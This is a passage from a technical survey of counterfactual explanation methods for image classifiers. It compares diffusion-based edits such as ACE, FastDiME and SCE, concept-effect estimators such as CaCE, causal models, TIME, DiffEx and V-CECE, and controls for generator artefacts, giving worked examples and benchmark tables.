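F_τ adds a little noise to the candidate x′ and then removes it, which wipes out most faint, precise patterns. To flip the class, the attack has to find a change that survives this process. ACE makes 50 updates, each with five denoising steps out of a possible 50, and backpropagates through all five. It uses much less noise than DiME because, with more noise, the process itself might change the class.

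The cleaning still alters details unrelated to the class, such as the hairstyle in a test on smiles. So ACE marks the pixels that changed most and runs the diffusion model once more. At each step, it replaces everything outside the marked area with the original image at the same noise level. In the final image, the marked area contains the edit, blended into its surroundings, and the rest is identical to the original. For a smile classifier, this lowered FID from 1.87 to 1.27 and the average number of facial attributes that changed from 3.48 to 2.94, without lowering the flip rate.

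ACE denoises images on a shortened schedule with fewer, larger steps. When Jeanneret and colleagues denoised the attacked images with the full schedule, without repainting, 93.4% still flipped the smile classifier, compared with 99.97% under the shortened schedule. The difference suggests that a small share of the changes were specific to the shortened schedule.

"Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations" also tests ACE's edits on real photographs. Many of the edits from "young" to "old" made the person frown, and when one person was photographed before and after frowning, the classifier's answer also changed from "young" to "old". Other edits suggested that the smile classifier responded to high cheekbones and red cheeks. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up raised the smile score. These are single cases, but they test whether the classifier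 responds to the same feature when no generator is involved, which scores on edited images cannot do.

ACE had more difficulty with ImageNet. When it edited zebras into sorrel horses and sorrels into zebras, it changed the classifier's prediction for 47% of the images with one distance measure and 81% with another. For two breeds of cat, the rates were 85% and 97%. Jeanneret and colleagues think the zebra and sorrel rates were lower because the classifier uses the surroundings as well as the animal, and an edit limited to a small area cannot replace a savannah with a paddock.

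### Speed and image quality

Weng and colleagues timed several methods on one graphics card with 1,000 CelebA faces of 128 by 128 pixels, using the same smile classifier and diffusion model throughout. The quality figures below are for the same task. FID compares the edited images with their own originals. sFID compares them with the originals of other images, so that copied pixels do not improve the score. Lower is better for both.

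| Method | Seconds per image | Memory | Flip rate | Average target score | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 43.8 | 1.6 GB | 97.2% | 0.91 | 3.17 | 4.89 |
| ACE, absolute distance | 8.3 | 13.1 GB | 97.6% | 0.80 | 1.27 | 3.97 |
| ACE, squared distance | 8.3 | 13.1 GB | 84.3% | 0.67 | 1.90 | 4.56 |
| FastDiME | 2.8 | 1.6 GB | 99.0% | 0.90 | 4.18 | 6.13 |
| FastDiME, two passes | 5.4 | 1.6 GB | 98.9% | 0.90 | 3.24 | 5.23 |

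FastDiME is by far the fastest, and ACE's images are the closest to real photographs. Weng and colleagues claim that FastDiME is 20 times faster than DiME, but that figure applies without the mask. With the mask, it is about 16 times faster. Its two-pass version finds the mask in the first pass and keeps it fixed in the second. Like DiME, FastDiME does not backpropagate through the denoising network. GMD, a related method that does, took about three times as long per batch as FastDiME without the mask.

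The quality columns do not compare the methods on quite equal terms. ACE needs only to cross the decision boundary, while DiME and FastDiME aim for a high classifier score, which takes a larger change. ACE's images therefore stay closer to the originals, which lowers its FID regardless of the generator's quality. Copying parts of the original also lowers its sFID somewhat. FID and sFID can differ widely. On larger CelebA faces edited for a smile, ACE's FID was 3.21 and DiME's 18.1, but their sFIDs were 20.2 and 27.7.

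Flip rates also vary between papers. For the age classifier, Jeanneret and colleagues report that ACE with squared distance flipped 99.35% of the images, while Weng and colleagues measured 77.5% with the same classifier and diffusion model. Jeanneret and colleagues also say ACE is 3.6 times faster than DiME, whereas the timings above give 5.3. Their figure matches the ratio of DiME's 1,800 network runs to ACE's roughly 500, so it may not be based on measured time.

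Settings can affect flip rates more than the choice of method does. DiME flipped 41% of the larger CelebA faces with its default settings, and 97% once Jeanneret and colleagues raised its guidance strength. A low flip rate for an older method in a newer paper, such as FastDiME's 16% on CIFAR-10 in the CounterFlow comparison, may therefore partly reflect how little the method was tuned.

### Fixing the region in advance

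In FastDiME and ACE, the search determines where the image changes. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, argue that this prevents clear conclusions. If an edit changes the glasses, the skin and the hairline, a viewer who already suspects the glasses may conclude, through confirmation bias, that they changed the classifier's prediction.

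Sobieski and colleagues change only a region of the image chosen beforehand, which a user can draw by hand. They treat the task as inpainting, in which a model fills a gap in a picture to match its surroundings, and they use the classifier to steer what goes into the gap. The underlying model is a Schrödinger bridge, a relative of the diffusion model that moves between two chosen sets of images, whereas an ordinary diffusion model moves between images and pure noise. They report a large improvement over earlier methods.

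When the edit is limited to the region around the glasses, any change in the classifier's prediction must come from something inside that region. Concept-driven tests need the same control, which lets a person check one suspicion at a time. The edit can still change more than one property, because new skin and eyebrows replace the frame. The method also doesn't help with properties that have no location, such as the picture's overall colour, and users will only test a watermark in the corner if they think to draw a region around it.

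Luu and colleagues also fix the regions before the edit, choosing small ones that matter to the classifier. They then mask the rest while denoising the image with a latent diffusion model, which works on an autoencoder's compressed codes instead of pixels. Discarding the gradient outside the regions removes adversarial changes to the background, so the attack can run for more steps. The choice of regions is the weak point, because if they come from a heat map, the counterfactual can't reveal anything the heat map missed.

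*MaskDiME* (2026) returns to using edit regions that change during the process. Two masks that follow the classifier's gradients restrict each update to the relevant part of the image. The method needs no additional training, and the paper reports precise edits with very little graphics memory.

### Following a smoothed copy of the classifier

Masks control where an image is edited, but they don't fix a bad gradient. Bender and colleagues' Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) addresses this by averaging the classifier's gradient over nearby images.

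Suppose the logit for "old" falls by 1 for each unit that an image moves towards "young", with a small ripple of height 0.1 and wavelength 0.1 on top of this trend. The ripple's slope reaches about 6.3, much steeper than the trend, so a search that follows the gradient gets stuck in the first dip. Averaging the slope over one wavelength cancels the ripple and leaves the steady fall of 1 per unit.

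Averaging directly over a space with tens of thousands of dimensions would take far too many samples. Bender and colleagues instead train a second network to imitate the classifier's answers, and train it in ways that favour smoothness. The training data include adversarially altered images and blends of two images, and the network uses smoother activation functions that never have a gradient of exactly zero. The search then runs as follows:

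1. It starts from the original image, adds noise, and denoises the result with the diffusion model.
2. It computes the gradient of the smoothed copy's logit, backpropagates it through the denoising steps, and moves the image a small step against it.
3. It blocks any movement that would repeat a change made in an earlier counterfactual for the same image.
4. It resets regions that have hardly changed to the original pixels, with the same kind of repainting that ACE uses once at the end.
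5. It returns to the first step until the original classifier, not the copy, gives the new class.

The algorithm then repeats the procedure to find a second counterfactual, which cannot change what the first one changed. If the first removed the glasses, the second has to keep them and change something else, such as the grey hair. Bender and colleagues obtained one or two distinct counterfactuals per image. For a smile classifier, one counterfactual covered the smile with heavy make-up and another outlined the face in black without changing the mouth. Finally, the algorithm groups similar changes across the dataset and ranks the groups by size of change.

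Bender and colleagues tested each part by switching it off on their artificial Square images, where the label depends on the brightness of a square but the classifier has learned to use the background. In this table, sparsity (0 to 100) measures how strongly an edit concentrates on a few properties, and diversity (0 to 200) measures how much two counterfactuals for the same image differ. Higher is better for both.

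| Version | Flip rate | Flips that carried over to another copy | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 100% | 96.1% | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 88.8 | 74.8 |
| Without the sparsity steps | 100% | 93.6% | 61.7 | 6.5 |
| Without smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 100 | 37.0 |
| Without locks | 98.0% | 89.0% | 94.0 | 7.4 |

Smoothing matters most, because without it the search almost never reached the other class. The remaining scores in that row are based on so few images that they mean little. ACE, which also has no smoothing, flipped only 3.4% of the same images. Diversity fell without the sparsity steps, probably because the locks use the same repainting to protect regions.

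The Square images vary in only four ways, though, and the result does not hold for every classifier. On ordinary smiling faces, ACE, DiME and FastDiME flipped the classifier's prediction for at least 99% of the images without smoothing, and SCE did so for 81%.

SCE is guided by a robust network instead of the classifier being explained, so it raises the same question as DVCE, though the doubt is smaller. DVCE's robust classifier learned to tell the classes apart independently, and may never have used the explained classifier's shortcuts. SCE's network is a copy trained on the explained classifier's predictions, so a bold watermark that affects the original should affect the copy too. The copy may lose a dependence on faint, precise patterns, because its training teaches it to ignore them. An engineer who suspects a subtle scanner artefact should therefore not rely on SCE alone.

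### Using a generator that already exists

All the methods that Weng and colleagues timed used a diffusion model trained on CelebA faces. To use them on a new kind of scan, a hospital would first have to train a diffusion model on such scans. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) instead uses large pretrained models, Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs and PathLDM for microscope images of tissue.

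The method combines parts of its predecessors. An encoder compresses the original image, and the search steers the generator's denoising of the compressed code. The gradient comes from a smoothed copy of the classifier, as in SCE, and the clean image from a one-step estimate, as in FastDiME. Stable Diffusion 3 uses flow matching with time running from the image at t = 0 to noise at t = 1, so the estimate is simpler:

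$$\hat{z}=z_t-t\,v(z_t,t)$$

In the earlier flow-matching example, the point at t = 0.25 was 3 and the velocity was 4. The clean code is the value at the start of the line, so its estimate is 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. One mask limits each edit to the areas that change most, and another prevents edits to areas that earlier counterfactuals changed.

Skipping the training of a generator lowers accuracy somewhat. On a blond-hair classifier, 86.7% of the flips carried over to a smoothed copy of the classifier, compared with 100% for SCE. Zeid and Bender attribute the gap to SCE's specially trained diffusion model. They also ran the tests at 128 pixels, far below the 1,024 at which Stable Diffusion 3 works best. When they used the original classifier's gradient instead of the smoothed copy's, only 44.4% carried over. Averaging the gradient over several noisy copies of the image, which takes much less compute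 than training a new network, raised the share to 80.0%. The classifier used to check the flips was itself a smoothed copy, trained in much the same way as the one used for guidance, so the test favours smoothing.

These scores are not directly comparable with those in the SCE paper, because Zeid and Bender reimplemented and retuned the older methods. On the tissue images, 60.0% of FastDiME's flips carried over in the SCE paper and 36.0% in Zeid and Bender's.

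Zeid and Bender show example faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and say that earlier methods could not reach this size, although LeapFactual had already edited GAN-generated faces of that size. In one example, an edit for the blond-hair classifier also changes the eye colour, which FastDiME's lower-resolution edits did not show. Zeid and Bender take the change as evidence that the classifier uses blue eyes as a sign of blond hair. That is plausible, because the two often occur together in the photographs. But Stable Diffusion 3 was presumably also trained on many images of blond people with blue eyes, and it may have changed the eyes to match the hair. Changing only the eyes and recording the classifier's logit would separate the two explanations.

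## Editing a named concept and measuring the response

An engineer who suspects that a blond-hair classifier also relies on blue eyes can change the eye colour in many portraits and record the average change in the classifier's score. The test uses only the classifier's output, so it works without access to the network's internals.

### Switching a concept on and off

Goyal and colleagues call the quantity she wants the causal concept effect, or CaCE:

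$$\text{CaCE}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f(g(z_n,1))-f(g(z_n,0))\big]$$

Here f is the classifier's score for one class and I is an image. The term do(C = 1) means putting the concept C into the picture, whatever else usually appears with it. On the right, g is the decoder of the conditional VAE, which generates an image from each latent code z_n with the concept and another without it. The decoder also receives the class label, which stays the same both times, so a picture of a bicycle still shows a bicycle when the cars are removed.

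A plain comparison of photographs with and without the concept would give a different number, because it also picks up correlations in the data.

In the sampling variant, the codes are random draws, and the result describes the classifier's behaviour on a whole class. In the encoding variant, which can explain a single image, the VAE's encoder computes the code of a real photograph, the decoder draws a copy with the concept reversed, and the classifier scores both. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell men from women on faces where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave one photograph a score of 0.88 for "woman" and the copy without glasses 0.40, an effect of 0.48. With a classifier trained on a 60–40 split, removing the glasses from another face lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.92.

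To check the estimates, Goyal and colleagues made images in which they could perform the edit exactly. Each image in one set shows a red or green bar and is labeled by whether the bar is horizontal or vertical. Another set shows bathrooms and showers, with the same object pasted into some of the scenes at a fixed size and place. The table gives the percentage of each class that has the concept (a red bar or the pasted object).

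| Pictures | Share with the concept, by class | True effect | Sampling variant | Encoding variant | Plain comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
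| Rooms | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Rooms | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The plain comparison overstates the effect in every row. In the first row, the classifier ignores colour, yet red bars score higher because more of them are horizontal. The sampling variant is never off by more than about 0.06. The encoding variant finds only about half of the effect when the concept and the label nearly always occur together. Goyal and colleagues don't explain this shortfall, but the encoder may store some of the colour in the latent code, so that reversing the switch only partly repaints the bar.

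On handwritten digits in which each digit had its own typical colour, both variants gave estimates within 0.005 of the true values, while the plain comparison was about 0.06 too high. The largest possible effect in this test is 0.2. A better generator made the estimates more accurate, with a convolutional encoder bringing the VAE's estimates 8% to 49% closer to the true effect than a simpler encoder did.

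Nobody knows the true effect of blond hair in CelebA photographs, so Goyal and colleagues used a second image editor, StarGAN, as a reference. This time the encoding variant agreed with the StarGAN estimate to within 0.01, and the sampling variant was off by up to 0.09. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the StarGAN estimate also compares a real photograph with a generated copy, so both estimates may share the same error.

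Goyal and colleagues also propose two checks for when the true effect is unknown. If the concept is the class label, the effect should be large, and on the coloured digits it was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. If the concept is a random, unrelated mark, the effect should be near zero, and it was 0.003. An estimate that fails either check is probably badly wrong, but one that passes both can still be wrong, because the edit may change other properties along with the concept.

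The method needs a concept label for every training image. It also assumes that each concept can change while the others stay the same, which fails for pairs such as baldness and grey hair.

### Letting other properties follow

The VAE holds all other concepts fixed, but in the world properties affect one another. Someone who grows older also tends to go grey. A structural causal model describes such dependences by giving each variable a formula:

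$$x_k := f_k(\epsilon_k;\,\text{pa}_k)$$

Here pa_k stands for the variable's direct causes, its "parents". The noise ε_k stands for everything else that made this particular case what it is. A causal graph draws an arrow from each parent to its effect. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, used neural networks for the formulas, which makes it possible to include images among the variables. A counterfactual then takes three steps:

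1. Abduction: infer the noise behind this image and its measured properties.
2. Action: set the chosen variable to a new value and cut the arrows that lead into it.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on it, with the same noise.

For example, their test data contain handwritten digits altered so that thicker strokes are brighter. A digit with stroke thickness t and noise ε has a brightness of 191σ(0.5ε + 2t − 5) + 64, where σ is the S-shaped function that turns a logit into a score. If a digit has thickness 2 and brightness 136, then ε = 1, and the digit is brighter than the 115 typical for its thickness. If the thickness becomes 3 and ε stays at 1, the brightness rises to 220, which is still above the 204 typical for the new thickness.

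For the image itself, the noise consists of a latent code z and a remainder for each pixel that the decoder could not reproduce. In the version Pawlowski and colleagues tested, the result simplifies to

$$\tilde{x}=x+\big[\mu(z;\widetilde{\text{pa}})-\mu(z;\text{pa})\big]$$

where μ is the decoder's picture and the tilde marks the changed values. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.50, and the decoder draws it as 0.45 under the old properties and 0.30 under the new ones. The edited pixel becomes 0.35. The encoding variant of the previous method would use 0.30 and so count the decoder's error of 0.05 as part of the edit.

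The assumed causal graph determines what changes along with the chosen variable. Pawlowski and colleagues increased the stroke thickness of digits by 2 under three graphs and compared the results with the true edited digits. With no arrows, the image did not change, and the average pixel error was 41.6. With arrows from thickness and brightness to the image but none between the two, the strokes grew thicker while the brightness stayed the same, and the error was 31.8. With the correct graph, the error was 17.6.

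Overall fit to the data would not have identified the correct graph. The model with the second, incorrect graph reconstructed digits slightly better (an error of 4.26 against 4.43) and gave the whole dataset a higher likelihood, although the model with the correct graph predicted brightness from thickness better.

Someone explaining a classifier therefore has to decide which effect to measure. If the graph has an arrow from age to hair colour, making the man in the portrait younger also darkens his hair, and the change in the classifier's score is the total effect of age, including the effect of the darker hair. To find out whether the classifier responds to grey hair itself, they have to change the hair and hold age fixed, as the conditional VAE does.

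Pawlowski and colleagues did not use their model to explain a classifier, but one could do so by comparing the classifier's scores for the original and edited images. They also applied the model to brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, with age, sex, brain volume and the volume of the fluid-filled ventricles as variables. Raising the age produced slightly larger ventricles and a smaller brain, whereas changing brain volume directly had the opposite effect on the ventricles. These results depend on the assumed graph, and nobody can observe the true counterfactual. A second scan of the same person some years later could provide a rough check.

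The model also requires that every variable has a measured value and that no hidden cause affects two variables. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), researchers had applied the approach to graphs of five variables, and scaling it up was an open problem.

The first step, recovering the noise from the image, is the weakest. Another survey, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), reports that several studies stress reversibility, the ability to run the model backwards from an image to its noise. A VAE is only approximately reversible. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) addresses a deeper problem. If a VAE's latent codes are independent of the named variables, the data generally cannot determine a unique set of codes, so "the same noise" is not well defined. The paper's hierarchical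 VAE instead makes the codes depend on the variables. Changing a variable then changes the codes too, and the method keeps only the noise behind the codes fixed.

### Learning a word for each class

The methods so far need a generator trained on labelled images. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion can already draw a great many concepts, which saves this training. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, use Stable Diffusion in a method called TIME, which needs the classifier's predictions but not its gradients. It works in four steps:

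1. It learns a new "word", a list of numbers that Stable Diffusion treats like a word in a prompt, for the general look of the dataset.
2. It learns another such word for each class, using only the images that the classifier assigned to that class.
3. It runs the diffusion process backwards from the original image under the word for the predicted class, up to an intermediate noise level.
4. It removes the noise under the word for the target class.

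The backward run uses an exactly reversible form of diffusion, so any change should come from the new word. At each step, the method combines two predictions of the noise:

$$\hat{\epsilon}=(1+w)\,\epsilon(z_t,C_{\text{target}})-w\,\epsilon(z_t,C_{\text{source}})$$

Suppose w is 4 and the predicted noise at one position is 0.2 under "young" and 0.3 under "old". The result is 5 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2, which exaggerates the difference. Where both predictions are 0.3, the result is also 0.3, so whatever the two words have in common tends to stay the same. Ordinary guidance uses an empty prompt in place of the source word, "old". In a test on 1,000 faces, ordinary guidance flipped 75.9% of the classifier's predictions, and this version flipped 92.9%.

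On CelebA faces at 256 by 256 pixels, TIME flipped 97.1% of smile predictions and 89.9% of age predictions. It took 45 seconds per image, compared with 62 for ACE and 163 for DiME. But a face-recognition network matched only 79.3% of the age edits to the original person, against 95.0% for DiME and at least 99.6% for ACE. On driving scenes that a classifier sorts into "stop" and "move", TIME flipped 81.8% of predictions and altered most of each picture.

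The classifier affects the editing only by sorting the images from which the method learns the class words. Suppose an age classifier responds only to glasses. If the people it labels "old" also tend to have grey hair and wrinkles, the learned word for "old" will include all three features, and the edit will remove them all. The prediction will flip, but the viewer can't tell that only the glasses mattered.

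### Taking the concepts from a vision-language model

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, start from concepts that already have names. Their method, DiffEx, gives a vision-language model (a model that takes both pictures and text as input) a few example images and asks for a list of visible attributes, arranged from general to specific. For birds, one branch runs from the beak to its colour and then to particular colours. A text-driven editor based on Stable Diffusion XL adds or changes each attribute s in a set of images, and DiffEx scores its influence on the classifier:

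$$I(s)=\Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(g(x_i,s))-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\Big|$$

Here g is the editor and x_i are the original images. Testing every attribute and combination would take too long, so DiffEx starts with the general attributes, keeps the few with the highest scores, and tests their subtypes. It keeps only subtypes that score higher than their parent.

This shortcut can miss influential attributes. If eyewear has a weak influence, the search never reaches tinted lenses, even if they would change the score a lot. Opposite effects can also cancel. An attribute that raises the logit by 0.5 on half the faces and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half has an influence of zero, because the formula averages before it takes the absolute value.

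Adding a collar made a classifier more likely to label an animal a dog, probably because collars were more common on dogs in its training photographs. Changing lip colour or eye make-up alone had little effect on an age classifier, but changing both made it classify the face as much younger. An earlier search that changed one attribute at a time and stopped when the effects were weak would have missed this.

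Kazimi and colleagues argue that DiffEx finds more attributes than StylEx, such as ten versus eight for perceived age. However, the StylEx lists appear to come from its own paper, which explained different classifiers, so a longer list doesn't show that DiffEx explains any one classifier more fully. In a user study on birds, participants correctly picked the attribute shown by an explanation 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM heat maps. Participants rated how well the edits left other properties unchanged at about 3.2 for both birds and faces, below their ratings for edit quality (3.4 and 3.7).

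### When people and classifiers change their answers

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) takes its concepts from lists of the objects in each picture. For a street scene labelled "stop", it finds the most similar scene labelled "move" and works out the smallest total change that turns the first scene's list into the second's by adding, removing or replacing objects. It measures the size of each change using WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, so replacing a car with a truck is a smaller change than replacing it with a tree. Stable Diffusion then makes one edit at a time, and the classifier labels the picture after each edit until the label changes.

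Spanos and colleagues tried three ways of ordering the edits. In the first, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks at the current picture and chooses the next edit. In the second, the edits that matter most often across the whole class come first. The third uses that class-wide ranking to order the edits proposed for each picture.

They describe the full set of edits as the smallest that is guaranteed to change the class. But the guarantee applies to the lists of objects, not to the pictures. Even after every edit, a street has its own layout, light and road surface, and may contain things that nobody listed. One of the classifiers, a DenseNet, changed its prediction for only 85% to 89% of the scenes.

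In a survey, thirty-one people looked at sequences of edited pictures and marked the step at which they thought the answer should change from "stop" to "move". They also judged whether the images had obvious faults. The first four classifiers in the table are ordinary image networks, and the others are vision-language models that received the task as a written instruction.

| Classifier | Edits until it changed its answer | Edits until people would | Images without obvious faults |
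|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 60% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70% |

In one scene, a car blocks the road. Removing the car was enough to change the answers of the participants and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the DenseNet changed its answer only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building. Spanos and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models, all since superseded, recognise scenes in much the way people do, and that the ordinary networks do not.

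The gap is real, but its cause is less clear. Stable Diffusion damages the picture a little more with each edit, so a network whose prediction changes after the sixth edit may be responding to the damage. The comparison also favours the Claude models, because they were instructed to pay attention to the meaning of each class and Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped choose and place the edits.

The pattern also does not hold on a second set of pictures showing scenes such as bedrooms. ResNet18, an ordinary network, changed its answer after about 2.5 edits, while the two Claude models tested needed between 2.1 and 3.0. Spanos and colleagues call the survey an early insight because of its size.

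The list of objects may also explain part of the gap. Jeanneret and colleagues report that ACE flipped 99.9% of the same DenseNet's answers, mostly with small edits such as changing a red light. A light's colour is easy to name, but it is a property of an object, and V-CECE only adds, removes or replaces objects. If the DenseNet relies heavily on red lights, removing the car in front would have little effect, and the method would keep making irrelevant edits. A classifier can therefore seem to ignore meaningful concepts when the relevant one is missing from the list.

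### What each method needs and what it can miss

| Method | Needed from the classifier | Preparation | Source of the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional VAE | Scores | Training a generator on images with concept labels | Chosen by a person |
| Deep structural causal model | Scores, after the edit | Training on images with every variable measured, plus a causal graph | Chosen by a person |
| TIME | Predicted classes | A few hours of learning new words | None named in advance |
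| DiffEx | Scores | No training | Vision-language model |
| V-CECE | Predicted classes | Lists of the objects in each image | The object lists |

Unlike guided denoising, these methods do not need the classifier's gradients. Text-driven editors take the least preparation but give less control over the edit than a conditional VAE or a causal model, which has an explicit input for the concept. A text-driven editor asked to add a tractor to a street may also turn the street into a field, because its training data associate tractors with fields.

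A vision-language model can suggest far more concepts than most engineers would think of, but they will mostly be properties that people often write about. These cover a good deal for a cat or a face, but are unlikely to include a faint scanner artefact that no one has described. The two approaches therefore work well together, with a classifier-driven search suggesting a candidate and a concept-driven edit testing it on many other images. *SCE-LITE-HQ* did the first step when its search suggested blue eyes.

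*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) guides a diffusion model with a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts a set of named concepts and then derives the class from them. The search still follows a trained network, but through concepts that a person can understand. The search is limited to the concepts in the bottleneck.

A "no effect" result is also ambiguous for every method in the table. The classifier may not use the concept, or the editor may have left a trace of it, such as a faint outline of the glasses, that a viewer overlooks but the classifier still detects.

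## Effects caused by the generator instead of the concept

Even when an edit changes the classifier's output, the concept may not be the cause, because the generator itself can shift the score in three ways. It may lose detail when it rebuilds the photograph. It may leave artefacts, such as a faint grid or a blurred seam, that affect the score. It may also change a second property along with the intended one, because the two occurred together in its training data.

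### Splitting a measured drop

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an age classifier treats glasses as a sign of age. She has a conditional generator add glasses to a photograph of a young woman. The classifier scores the original 0.80 for "young" and the edited image 0.30, an apparent effect of 0.50.

She then runs the photograph through the generator with the glasses still switched off. This null edit should return the original, but the rebuilt face scores 0.65. Rebuilding alone therefore cost 0.15, and the edit accounts for the other 0.35:

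$$\underbrace{0.80-0.30}_{0.50}\;=\;\underbrace{0.80-0.65}_{\text{reconstruction: }0.15}\;+\;\underbrace{0.65-0.30}_{\text{edit: }0.35}$$

The woman in glasses also has greyer hair and more wrinkles than before. In the generator's training photographs, people in glasses were older on average, so it learned to draw the two together. To split the 0.35 between glasses and age, the engineer makes two more images from the same latent code. One ages the face by the same amount without adding glasses. The other adds glasses and turns the age control back until the face's apparent age matches the reconstruction's. An oracle classifier, a separately trained model that estimates a visible property, estimates the apparent age.

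| Image | Score for "young" |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.65 |
| Glasses only | 0.55 |
| Older face only | 0.45 |
| Glasses and older face | 0.30 |

The glasses account for 0.10 and the ageing for 0.25 if the glasses are counted first, or 0.15 and 0.20 if the ageing is counted first. The results differ because this classifier responds more strongly to glasses on an older face. Averaging the two orders gives 0.125 for the glasses, about 36% of the combined effect of 0.35.

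The subtraction also assumes that the generator degrades both images equally. If its training data contained few glasses, adding the frame may also add a smudge that is absent from the null edit, and any classifier response to that smudge remains in the 0.35.

Reconstruction loss can be large on images from a new source. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, pretrained a generator called RadCF on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital and adapted it to X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). RadCF uses flow matching in an autoencoder's latent space. When they adapted only the flow, the autoencoder's copies of the NIH X-rays had an average LPIPS distance of 0.097 from the originals, and null edits left large errors around the lungs. Adapting the autoencoder too reduced the distance to 0.047. Following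 the flow in discrete steps also adds error, which shrank about tenfold when they took 1,000 steps instead of 200, but taking more steps does not reduce the autoencoder's error.

### Control edits

The engineer has to judge the null edit by the classifier's output rather than by how similar the two pictures look. In the example, the reconstruction may look almost identical to the photograph and still lower the score by 0.15.

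Reversing the edit by removing the added glasses should return the classifier's score to its original 0.65. If the score returns only to 0.50, the generator lost something in the original image that it could not restore. But a full return doesn't rule out an entangled edit, because a generator that always ages the face when it adds glasses and makes it younger when it removes them would also pass this test.

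Goyal and colleagues' check with an unrelated mark also works on photographs. The engineer might repaint the wall behind the woman in the image, changing about as many pixels as the glasses do. If such edits typically shift the score by 0.10, a shift of 0.125 from the glasses is weak evidence that the classifier responds to glasses. It is hard to choose an unrelated concept for this comparison, because the classifier may have learned to use backgrounds.

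Non-generative controls alter the original photograph directly. The engineer could blur it as much as the generator does, or paste in a photographed pair of glasses. Xing and colleagues flipped, shifted and recoloured real X-rays to see how often a classifier changes its answer when the medical content stays the same. The patch method of Kelly and colleagues can also serve as a control, because it gives the same result on every run and can confine the change to a region the user picks. But it has its own artefacts. Its patches start as rectangles whose edges can leave hard lines, so Kelly and colleagues added a smoothing step.

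A second generator of a different type will usually make different reconstruction errors and artefacts. If both generators produce a similar effect, artefacts become a less likely explanation. Entanglement remains as likely as before if both generators learned from the same photographs, in which glasses and age are correlated.

### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, turned several of these checks into standard scores. They started from structural causal models, for which Galles, Pearl and Halpern had proved in 1998 that three properties hold for every counterfactual and together characterise it. Let F(x, pa, p̃a) be the image the generator returns for original x when the image's properties change from pa to p̃a. In a compact form that *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation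 with Semantic Abduction* (2025) also uses, the scores are

$$\text{composition}=d\big(x,\,F(x,\text{pa},\text{pa})\big)$$

$$\text{reversibility}=d\big(x,\,F(F(x,\text{pa},\widetilde{\text{pa}}),\,\widetilde{\text{pa}},\,\text{pa})\big)$$

$$\text{effectiveness}_k=d_k\big(\widetilde{\text{pa}}_k,\,\widehat{\text{Pa}}_k(F(x,\text{pa},\widetilde{\text{pa}}))\big)$$

Composition is the distance between the original image and its null edit, and reversibility is the distance between the original and the image after an edit is made and reversed. Lower is better for both. Effectiveness compares the intended value of the edited property with the value an oracle classifier predicts from the edited image. It is usually measured as accuracy for yes-or-no properties and as average error for numbers such as age. Researchers also use oracles to check the other properties, which should not have changed.

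Monteiro and colleagues tested the three scores on coloured handwritten digits. A "generator" that returned its input unchanged had perfect composition and reversibility, but only 10.5% of its images showed the requested digit, which is about chance. A decoder that never saw the original drew the requested digit 97% of the time, but its images had an average distance of 19.0 from the originals. An ordinary VAE had a distance of 6.0 after one null edit (an edit that requests no change) and 17.4 after ten, because small losses added up until little of the original digit remained. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the scores cannot show which model is best unless one model wins on all three, since a useless generator can win on two.

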